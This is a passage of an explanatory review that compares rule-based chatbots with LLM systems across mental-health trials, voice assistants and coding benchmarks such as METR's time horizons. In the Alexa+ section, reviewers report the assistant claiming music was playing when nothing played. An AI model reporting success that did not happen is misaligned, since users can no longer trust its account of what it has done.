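People with the rules-based version had more sessions and exchanges. Campellone and colleagues take this as a sign that the generative version was more efficient. But people may also have had more exchanges because they were correcting misunderstandings, or because they liked the rules-based version more.

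Most people in both groups thought they had the generative version. The share was about 66 per cent in each group, assuming everyone guessed one version or the other, so their guesses did not distinguish the two versions. More than half had never used ChatGPT, according to Woebot Health, so they may not have known what to look for. Regular users of LLMs might guess more accurately today.

Woebot Health also reports that symptoms improved in both groups, with no difference between them. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either version caused the improvement. It was also too small to detect modest differences between the versions.

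The team read all 2,207 replies the LLM had generated and found none that broke its safety rules, such as those against diagnosing people or giving medical advice. One was still a poor reply for a mental-health product, because it told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

Filters tightly restricted the LLM in this trial. One caught off-topic messages and steered users back to the exercise, and others checked each reply before users saw it. If a user had asked for help writing a difficult email to their boss, neither version would have written it.

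### LLMs added to other scripts

In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) gave an LLM a similarly small part in a diet-coaching bot. The original bot read people's food diaries and used templates to report their calories and nutrients. In a seven-week trial with 81 people, one group used that version. A second group got its messages reworded by a small model, Llama 3 8B, and a third could also get counselling from a version of the same model.

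In a separate test, people preferred the reworded messages about 65 per cent of the time. But the rewording didn't consistently bring people closer to their diet goals, improve their mood or make them use the bot more. Two of the 33 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

The old intent recogniser still interpreted what people typed, and many participants complained that it couldn't cope with typos or unexpected wording. Some were annoyed that the bot could do less than ChatGPT. They wanted meal recommendations, which the researchers had left out for safety reasons, and advice that took account of their food diaries, which the counselling model couldn't see. Li and colleagues are right that good scores on written text don't guarantee a useful product, but their trial is a poor guide to how much an LLM could help with someone's diet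 if it could see the diary and answer freely.

The LLM had slightly more to do in a bot that plays a bullied child so that volunteers at a children's helpline can practise. When the rule-based version doesn't recognise a message, it gives a stock reply about whatever the child currently wants. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) built a version in which an LLM instead answers what the volunteer said, and had 37 people try both. People found the LLM version more believable and liked it better, and there was weaker evidence that it was more engaging. None of the three hypotheses was about whether people became better counsellors.

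### Trials on depression and anxiety taken together

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 15 studies, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of LLM-based ones. It measured each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A positive number means people who used the chatbot improved more than the comparison group.

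| Chatbot and symptom | Studies | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, depression | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| LLM, depression | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Rule-based, anxiety | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| LLM, anxiety | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

Only the first effect is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that rule-based chatbots help with depression and LLMs don't. The estimate for LLMs is higher. Because it comes from only three studies, its interval is wide, ranging from serious harm to an enormous benefit. Similarly, if one painkiller helped a little in a trial of a thousand people, and another seemed to help more in a trial of ten but might have done so by chance, the trials wouldn't show that the first was better.

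Finding out which type of chatbot is better requires comparing the two effects directly. Du and colleagues did this and found no significant difference for either symptom. For depression, the results are consistent with anything from an advantage of 0.57 for rule-based chatbots to an advantage of 0.75 for LLMs. That interval is too wide to rule out a difference that would matter a lot to patients, although Du and colleagues say the difference is not practically significant.

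Even with more studies, this comparison would be awkward because the two kinds of chatbot were tested against different alternatives. The benefit of rule-based chatbots for depression was significant only when compared with no treatment, not with self-help books. Three of the five LLM studies on anxiety compared the chatbot with human care, which should be much harder to beat. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of such studies, notes that some trials have the opposite problem, because they compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material.

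A second analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, shows much the same gap among adolescents and young adults. Rule-based chatbots had a small but significant effect on depression. Chatbots that pick replies from a stored collection did better, and generative ones may have had a large effect, though the interval was wide.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 people to an LLM app built for therapy, a general-purpose LLM (ChatGPT) or no treatment. After three weeks, compared with the untreated group, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy app and 0.44 more with ChatGPT. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

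The trial had no rule-based chatbot, and it was too small to show that the app and ChatGPT work equally well. People also knew which group they were in, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to feel better. Still, the researchers told the ChatGPT group only to talk about whatever was bothering them. If larger trials confirm the result, ChatGPT will have matched a specialised product at a job that Woebot's makers spent years writing and refining scripts for.

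### Why the differences are often small

These trials mostly tested LLMs on jobs that developers had already chosen for the older bots, which limits how much an LLM can improve the results. When the median user of an intent-based assistant completes seven tasks out of eight, a perfect replacement can add only one. Woebot's exercises follow a fixed order, and an LLM that has to keep to it can only recognise problems better and phrase its replies more naturally. In a test like that, even a far more capable system would look like a more fluent version of the older bot.

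LLMs had a clearer advantage when people described problems in their own words and the answer was somewhere in the company's documents. The subject was still narrow at Microsoft and T-Tech, but the requests varied more than the menus and scenarios allowed for. This is good evidence that LLMs cope better with variety within a subject, but little evidence about whether the same system can switch subjects, such as from bonuses to tax returns, because nobody asked these bots to do that.

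Companies often have good reasons to limit what an LLM can say. A scripted bot can misunderstand a question about a bonus, but it can't make up a payment date. *A comparative study of chatbot response generation* (2023) recommends combining scripts with LLMs, and several of the systems described here do so. A company whose customers only ask the same thirty questions may gain little from replacing its old bot.

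Nearly all of these results come from models that developers have since improved on. Woebot used text-davinci-003, and the factory assistant used GPT-3.5. The diet bot used Llama 3 8B, which was a small model even in 2024, and the ChatGPT group in the therapy trial mostly used GPT-4o. T-Tech's newer trial used models from 2026, but even GPT-5.5 now has successors. The disappointing nutrition results, in particular, are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

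A better model doesn't always help, though. At Microsoft, users asked for an engineer in 10 per cent of sessions with GPT-4 and 8.4 per cent with GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 was the stronger model and cost about 25 times as much per question. The difference was not significant, but with only about 200 sessions for each model, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. But once a model can find the right paragraph in the help documents and explain it clearly, a better one may have little left to improve.

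## What happened when voice assistants were rebuilt on language models?

In 2025 and 2026 Amazon, Google and Apple replaced the intent-based systems behind their voice assistants with LLMs. Many people kept the same speaker and went on asking it for the same things, so the change is a natural experiment, meaning a comparison that nobody set up for research but that can still show what the LLM does. The new assistants can handle far more requests, but Alexa+, Amazon's successor to Alexa, was worse than Alexa at some of the simple tasks people had bought their speakers for.

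The experiment is rough because the companies changed voices, apps and links to other services along with the model, and most of the evidence comes from reviewers who compared the new assistant with their memory of the old one. The old one wasn't perfect either. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, writes that the original Alexa had more and more trouble with basic requests, until the family lost interest in it.

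### What people used the old assistants for

Ars Technica's *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) reports that people largely used the old Alexa for simple tasks such as setting timers and checking the weather. Kevin Roose of the New York Times had five Alexa speakers and used them for little more than those tasks and music, according to his review, which also appeared in The Star as *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, writes that he relied on Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages, and had learned not to count on it for anything else. These habits show which commands worked, but not everything people would have liked to ask.

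Siri could do very badly on questions of fact. MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) describes how the blogger Paul Kafasis asked it who had won each of the 58 Super Bowls played by January 2025. Siri got 20 right, or 34 per cent, and credited the Philadelphia Eagles with 33 wins they never had, though a simple list of winners would have been enough to answer every question correctly. A test on one subject can't show how Siri did on questions in general, but it does show that an assistant built on fixed rules could also give false answers.

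Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* compares old and new more directly, using requests from Apple's original Siri demonstration. In 2018, Siri treated a question about what was on that weekend as a request for news, and after two rephrasings it ran a web search. The 2026 version checked the user's calendar and found a ticketed show in a marketing email. Given the jumbled request "Take me drunk I'm home", it identified the destination but offered driving directions, even though the request suggested the user was drunk.

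### What improved

The new assistants are much better at requests that combine several commands. Roose set three kitchen timers, for 15, 25 and 45 minutes, in one sentence. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025), Daniel Wroclawski could adjust the lights, thermostat and blinds in one request, which used to take three commands. If an assistant has 30 simple commands, there are 24,360 ways to say three different ones in a row, and nobody would write an intent for each. A developer could write a rule that splits sentences at "and", but would then need another rule for "turn off all the lights except my bedside lamp".

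Alexa+ also handles loose wording better. Wroclawski could ask for "the light over the sink" without using the lamp's exact name, and when he said that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the fan. His five-year-old's pauses and repeated words had regularly confused the old Alexa, but the new one understood the boy almost every time. It could also answer his questions, such as how people make aeroplanes, and take follow-up questions without anyone repeating its name.

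Alexa+ also improved routines, which are sets of actions that run at a certain time or when something happens. Wroclawski asked for the garden lights to come on if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ set this up for 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told Del Rey that one sentence could replace at least 18 steps in the Alexa app.

Alexa+ doesn't always set up a routine correctly the first time. matter-smarthome's *AI Trend* describes a routine in which only the lights were supposed to depend on whether it was night. Alexa+ needed three attempts and left the faulty first version in the system, where it could conflict with the later ones. Setting up the routine this way might still be quicker than using the app, as long as the user notices the leftover version.

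### What got worse

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy used Alexa+ for several months before reviewing it for The Verge in autumn 2025. Siegler quotes the review at length in *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve*. Some requests took up to 15 seconds, and Tuohy often waited more than ten for the weather or a song. The old Alexa would run the bathroom fan for 15 minutes when asked. Alexa+ sometimes turned the fan on but never off, and at other times said it needed to create a routine, which then didn't run. Tuohy tried about a dozen times without getting a consistent result.

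Roose had cancelled alarms with the old Alexa hundreds of times, but Alexa+ ignored a request to cancel one. WIRED's *Why Is Alexa+ So Bad?* (2026) reports that when asked for a song by Lucy Dacus, Alexa+ searched YouTube for the words of the request. A second attempt ended on the home screen.

The most worrying failures were those Alexa+ reported as successes. It told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when it wasn't. The technology reviewer David Pogue had the same problem in 2026, which he describes in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. After playing the wrong piece twice, Alexa+ said that Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" was playing, but nothing played. Hours later, Pogue discovered that Alexa+ had listed his Spotify account as a free one, which can't play a song on request. A fixed error message about the account would have saved him the trouble.

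Pogue tried 135 tasks, and Alexa+ got about half of them right. Many of the tasks came from Amazon's list of new things to try, and the old Alexa would have failed plenty of them, so this figure doesn't measure how far Alexa declined. Alexa+ handled his calendar without a mistake. Amazon replied that most customers were having a better experience and that it had started fixing several of the bugs.

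A better comparison would be easy to run. According to TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology*, users can return to the old Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", and rejoin Alexa+ just as easily. A few hundred households could toss a coin each week to decide which version to use, and record what they asked for and whether they got it.

### Why simple commands became harder

Given Tuohy's request to run the fan for 15 minutes, an intent-based assistant runs code that somebody has already written and tested, which turns the fan on, waits and turns it off. The same words lead to the same valid command every time.

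An LLM has to produce the command afresh:

1. The model receives the request along with a description of the devices in the house and the tools it can use.
2. It picks a tool and names the right device, in exactly the format the tool requires.
3. If no tool accepts a length of time, it has to combine two actions or build a routine.
4. An ordinary program carries out the command, and the model writes a reply based on the result.

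If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. A different choice at the third step would also explain why Tuohy's fan behaved differently from day to day. Tuohy's review suggests that the cause was either a bad translation by the LLM or a gap in the device's own software, but this is an outsider's guess.

The model's reply is also generated text. If the music service returns no result or an unclear one, "the song should be playing now" is still a likely continuation of the conversation. A traditional program can make the same false statement, but only where a developer has written it in.

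A developer can remove the randomness by making the model always pick the most probable token, so that identical input gives identical output. That wouldn't be enough to make the assistant reliable, because the input includes the earlier conversation and the list of devices, which change, and a model can also be consistently wrong. People can work around consistent mistakes, though. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, told Roose that longtime users had learned to "speak Alexa", using phrases they knew would work. Some of the old assistant's reliability therefore came from its users, and testing the new assistant with the same phrases favors the old one.

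The delays have a similar cause. The model has to process long instructions and then write its command one token at a time, sometimes over several rounds. Rausch recalled an early internal demonstration in which a song took more than 30 seconds to start.

### Three failures a month

People use voice assistants many times a day, so even a success rate of 99 per cent means repeated failures. At that rate, someone who gives ten commands a day will have about three fail each month.

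| Success rate | Failures per month | Chance of a month without any |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 15 | almost none |
| 80% | 60 | almost none |

The last column assumes that failures are independent. In practice they cluster, as they did with the fan, and people are likely to stop giving a command that keeps failing.

A missed alarm, which could make somebody late for work, matters more than three missed songs a month. Simple commands save so little time that a delay can cancel out the benefit. If walking to a light switch takes 15 seconds and saying the command takes three, an assistant that takes another 12 seconds to respond saves no time, even if it never fails. Tuohy's lights and thermostat did respond fast enough. By the pay-off formula given earlier, the same slow and fallible system is much more useful for a routine that takes several minutes to set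 up by hand.

### Keeping the fixed rules

Rausch said Amazon used more than 70 models, some from other companies such as Anthropic, with a system that sends each request to the most suitable one. Amazon groups its software and instructions into "experts" that each handle one type of task (Amazon, 2025). For smart home requests, according to Tuohy's review, the LLM turns what the user said into a request for fixed software, which then controls the device. This keeps the last step predictable, but the LLM can still misinterpret the user.

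Developers can also limit what the model can choose. When Pogue asked for a plumber, the screen offered four answers about timing, including "ASAP". He said "ASAP", and Alexa+ replied that it was Alexa, not Shaq. Pogue suggested that it should have listened only for the four answers on the screen. Restricting the choices prevents impossible commands, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from turning on the wrong fan.

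A stricter design would compare each request with a list of fixed commands first, and call the LLM only if nothing matched. "Turn on the kitchen light" would then work as quickly and predictably as before. The program would have to match the whole sentence, or "turn on the kitchen light when I get home" would switch it on at once. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes smart-home software that lets people decide how and when to use AI, so a household could leave its lights to fixed rules. Siegler proposed an even simpler design, in which the user would choose between two assistants by name, one for chores and one for chatting.

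### Google, Apple and the state of things in late 2026

Google began moving its speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini in autumn 2025 and released its first speaker designed for Gemini in June 2026. Google promises in *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) that people can give several commands at once and correct themselves mid-sentence. Reviewers disagreed about how well it works. In the favourable *Google Home Speaker Review*, Gemini set two thermostats from one casual request, but when asked to turn on the air conditioning, it chose the upstairs unit without checking. Pickr's *Google Home Speaker reviewed* found Gemini more frustrating than the assistant it replaced. The Verge praised the speaker but judged Gemini unready in *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn't ready for it*.

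Apple waited longer. In March, Willison (2025) quoted a report that Apple had delayed its new Siri because the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, someone giving ten commands a day would have 60 to 100 failures a month. Apple scrapped its first attempt to combine Siri's fixed rules with a generative model and started again, according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri*.

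Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026. It runs on Apple's own models and, for harder requests, a custom version of Google's Gemini (Stuff, *Siri AI vs ChatGPT*). Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considers its models worse than the competition's but thinks it benefits from being built into the phone, with access to the user's apps and personal information. Viticci also calls it dramatically better than the old Siri at the usual Siri tasks (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Beta*). Christoffel reports that Pogue tried 125 requests on it and was impressed.

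Pogue gave Siri AI and Alexa+ different requests, so his two tests don't compare them fairly. The tests still suggest that an assistant built on an LLM doesn't have to be as unreliable as Alexa+ was for him. Siri AI succeeded despite having weaker models, which suggests that good connections to apps and devices matter at least as much as model strength.

Alexa+ is now available to everyone in the United States and Canada, and Amazon offers early access in eight other countries. In Italy, *Alexa+ alla prova* (Moauro, June 2026) still found speed to be its weak point. In Germany, *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (mobiFlip, November 2026) describes switching it off after a week and complains that Amazon had spoiled things that used to work.

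### What Gary Marcus expected

In *How come smart assistants have virtually no ability to converse*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested five reasons why Amazon hadn't already put an LLM into Alexa. He was writing on 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT came out, and some of his reasons have held up better than others.

- *LLMs are unreliable, and people would stop using an assistant that often made mistakes.* Alexa+ was unreliable, and some people did give up on it, including Roose. But Wroclawski started talking to his speakers more than before, and Amazon says that customers in general are using Alexa+ more and more.
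- *Nobody can fully prevent LLMs from insulting people, giving bad advice or making things up.* Alexa+ invented a product recommendation for Roose and several films for the actor Ryan Gosling. Insults seem to be rarer, though it told Del Rey more or less that a fault with Spotify was his problem.
- *Amazon wouldn't risk lawsuits and damage to its brand.* It took the risk about two years later.
- *Free conversation would raise expectations that the assistant couldn't meet.* This happened. Del Rey asked for a table at a new sushi restaurant, but Alexa+ could book only through OpenTable, which the restaurant didn't use, so it gave him the phone number.
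- *LLMs produce words and not actions, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other reliably.* Developers did find a way, by running LLMs as agents. The fan and the alarm show that Amazon had more trouble with "reliably".

Marcus also doubted that LLMs would ever be good at working out what people want from what they say. This was his clearest mistake, since that ability improved the most. He was more accurate in predicting that a dependable product for millions of homes was a long way off. According to 9to5Mac, Alexa+ didn't fully launch in the United States until early 2026, more than three years after his post, and reviewers still found that they couldn't rely on it to play a song.

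## What programming work can each kind of system do alone?

Before LLMs, chatbots for programmers could look up facts about a project or run set commands, but they couldn't write new programs. GPT-3, released in 2020, solved none of 164 short programming exercises. By late 2026, the best LLMs could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, although that estimate is rough and comes from tidier tasks than most real work.

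Programming is a good test because a computer can run the code and check the result. People who disagree about whether LLMs understand code can still agree on whether the code worked.

### Running the code instead of reading it

Researchers used to score computer-written code mainly by how closely it resembled a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain why this works badly. There are many correct ways to write most programs, and one wrong character can ruin a program that otherwise matches the reference. They found that programs that didn't work often resembled the reference more closely than programs that did.

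They therefore ran each program against unit tests, which call it with particular inputs and check the outputs. Programmers judge one another's code in much the same way. A program that passes could still fail on an input that nobody tested, and these problems averaged only 7.7 tests each.

### Bots for programmers before LLMs

*MSRBot* (Abdellatif, Badran and Shihab, 2019) describes an intent-based bot that answers questions about a software project's code, change history and bug reports. If a programmer types "Who modified Utilities.java?", the bot recognises the intent, picks out the file name and runs a database query that its developers wrote for that purpose.

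MSRBot supported 15 common questions. Twelve people who used it to look things up in two large projects got 90.8 per cent of the tasks right, at a median of 40 seconds each. Without the bot, they got 25.2 per cent right and took 240 seconds. An LLM doesn't automatically do better at this job. *Synergizing LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2024) mentions an LLM chatbot with document search that usually failed to retrieve the data it needed to answer questions about a project.

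Other bots carried out commands. *Conversational DevBots for Secure Programming* (2022) describes Devy, a voice assistant that could handle steps such as submitting code changes for review. Devy ran on Amazon's Alexa platform. *A Tool-Augmented, GPT-4 Chatbot for Real-Time Repository Data Analysis* (2026) says it automated tasks such as creating a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the shared code. The programmer still had to write the changes.

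Some earlier software wrote code. Abdellatif and colleagues mention Repairnator, which watched Java projects for failing tests, reproduced the bug and generated a fix. It only did repairs, so nobody could ask it for a new program, such as a script to rename photographs.

Computer scientists had also worked since at least the 1960s on programs that turn a description into code. In 2019 Sumith Kulal and colleagues tested a neural network that translated pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program, into working code. Its first translation passed the tests 25.6 per cent of the time, and trying up to 100 variants raised this to 44.7 per cent. The network had an easier job than an LLM does, because a person had already worked out every step and written it down line by line. Most other systems of the time are hard to compare with this one, because their developers measured how closely the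 output resembled reference code, not whether the programs ran.

### From zero to full marks on HumanEval

The exercises that GPT-3 failed make up a benchmark called HumanEval. Each one gives the name of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model has to write the function. OpenAI's researchers wrote the exercises by hand because solutions to many existing exercises were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and so were in the training data.

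Codex is a model of the same type as GPT-3, trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code. Its success rate varied greatly from problem to problem. It succeeded on 90 per cent of attempts at adding one to every number in a list, 17 per cent of attempts at adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 per cent of attempts at unscrambling text that another function had scrambled in groups of three letters.

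The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems each system solved with one attempt and with 100.

| System | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | near 0 |
| Tabnine (autocomplete for programmers) | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-Neo | 6.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-J | 11.4 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 28.8 | 70.2 |

Training on code accounted for most of the difference in results. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, and a GPT model of the same size without that extra training solved none of the problems. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, whose training text was about 8 per cent GitHub code, scored in between. Starting from a model that had already learned ordinary language made Codex's training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't improve its results.

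To estimate the success rate with several attempts, they had the model write n programs for a problem and counted the number that passed, c. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs passes is then

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k of them fail. If 10 programs out of 200 pass, a single attempt works 5 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten attempts works 41 per cent of the time.

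Extra attempts help most when the results are easy to check. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with one attempt. It solved 77.5 per cent when it made 100 attempts and the researchers used unit tests to pick out one that worked. When they ran no tests and picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5 per cent, so most of the benefit depended on having tests.

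HumanEval soon became too easy. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a system based on GPT-4 that scored 94.4 per cent, which left almost no room to measure further progress. The survey also lists two scores for GPT-4 by itself, 67 and 82 per cent, so the measured difference between two models could depend on who tested them.

### Fixing real software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is closer to a programmer's job. The model gets a real problem report from a large open-source project, such as Django, along with the project's code, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model tested at the time, Claude 2, solved about 2 per cent of the problems. In August 2025 Aaron Staley put the best score at 75 per cent in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). That score came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked for clear instructions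 and fair tests. Its problems are easier, which explains some of the rise but can't explain most of it.

METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass these tests. According to the blog emptysqua.re, the rejected changes broke the project's conventions, damaged unrelated code or didn't really fix the bug. The blog also points out that human contributors often have to revise their work before a maintainer accepts it. SWE-bench's problems also come from public projects, so its creators, unlike HumanEval's, couldn't be sure that the answers were new to the models.

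### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmarks like these last only a few years before models get nearly everything right, and a percentage on one can't be compared with a percentage on another. METR's answer is to measure difficulty by how long a task takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The original 170 ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
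2. Skilled programmers attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.
3. An LLM agent attempts every task about eight times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

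The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p is one half.

For GPT-5, tdo gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The curve through these two points has a β of about 0.8 and predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones. Someone who needs an 80% success rate can therefore rely on it only for tasks of up to 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

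A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who learns which tasks an agent can complete can therefore get a success rate well above 50 per cent.

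### From two seconds to a working week

The estimates below for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the set of tasks to 228 in January 2026.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
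| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally because there were few tasks the model never solved. It solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks were unreliable.

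METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore added much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information for GPT-6 Astra's result and for a doubling time of 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that growth is still exponential, though models did worse on tasks requiring judgement.

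Growth in time horizons has probably sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Using the enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated that they doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. Estimates over such short periods depend heavily on a few models and on the choice of tasks, so the difference between 89 days and 3.6 months (about 110 days) doesn't show that progress has slowed.

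Part of the improvement came from agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in only two of 32 failures by o1, a later model. o1 gave up too early more often, but it was also failing on harder tasks.

### What horizon would ELIZA have?

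METR hasn't tested ELIZA, but we can guess that its horizon would be zero. If asked which of four files is a shell script, ELIZA would print a stock remark or reword part of the question as its reply. Even a program that guessed at random would be right only a quarter of the time, which is below the 50 per cent the horizon requires. A system that fails every task has a horizon of zero because the curve fits best when h is as small as possible.

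The old Alexa might have got some of METR's one-minute tasks right, such as looking up a simple fact from Wikipedia. But it would have failed at most of the three-second tasks, because no developer had written an intent for them. A single time horizon would describe Alexa badly, because the measure relies on success falling as tasks take people longer, and Alexa's success depended much more on whether somebody had prepared for the request.

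MSRBot shows how misleading a horizon could be. The 15 kinds of question it handles took people about four minutes each, and people usually got them wrong. If METR's tasks had been only those questions, MSRBot might have had a longer horizon than GPT-4. But on METR's actual tasks it would do no better than ELIZA. A long horizon is impressive only if the tasks vary a lot and nobody has prepared the system for each of them.

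LLMs have also had some preparation. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. But this training differs from writing an intent for a chatbot, because it also improves the model's results on problems its developers never saw.

### A steep climb that started from zero

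Whether these results show a "qualitative" difference depends on which systems we compare. Among LLMs, progress has been fast but fairly smooth. Going from two-second tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires about 16 doublings, which LLMs achieved in less than eight years, and no single model accounted for most of that progress. HumanEval scores also rose smoothly as researchers made Codex larger. If a qualitative difference means a sudden jump, there is little evidence of one among LLMs here.

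The difference between intent-based bots and LLMs is much sharper. MSRBot could answer 15 questions in 2019, and if its developers had added 15 more, it would have been no closer to writing a new function. GPT-Neo solved only 6.4 per cent of the HumanEval problems, but even that involved writing new functions, which no number of extra intents would have allowed a bot to do. If a tool counts as a different kind when it makes an impossible task possible, programming is a clear case.

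A sceptic could object that the comparison is unfair because the real predecessors of Codex were autocomplete programs and research systems like Kulal's, not chatbots. The ability to write code did arrive gradually rather than suddenly in 2021, since Tabnine, an autocomplete program, scored 2.6 per cent, about the same as one of the smallest versions of Codex. But Tabnine also used a neural network that had learned from code, so its score is better evidence that language models improved gradually than that intent-based bots were improving at all.

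### How wrong could the horizons be?

The time a long task takes people is often an estimate. METR's enlarged set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29 per cent of all 228 tasks had no valid human times, so METR used an expert's estimate.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways to test how much this matters. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but individual horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28, before counting other sources of error.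 METR also left out failed human attempts when calculating how long tasks take, and including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

The same proportional increase in horizon can also be a bigger achievement at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to curve, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore not much harder for an LLM than a two-minute one, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Much of the growth after GPT-4 fell within this range. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

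METR's time horizons also depend on whose time it measures. The people it hires have the right skills but, like new employees, don't know the project. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, these contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and AI agents' success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would mean 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for somebody who knows the code well. An experienced maintainer might therefore reasonably find the same agent much less impressive than a newcomer would.

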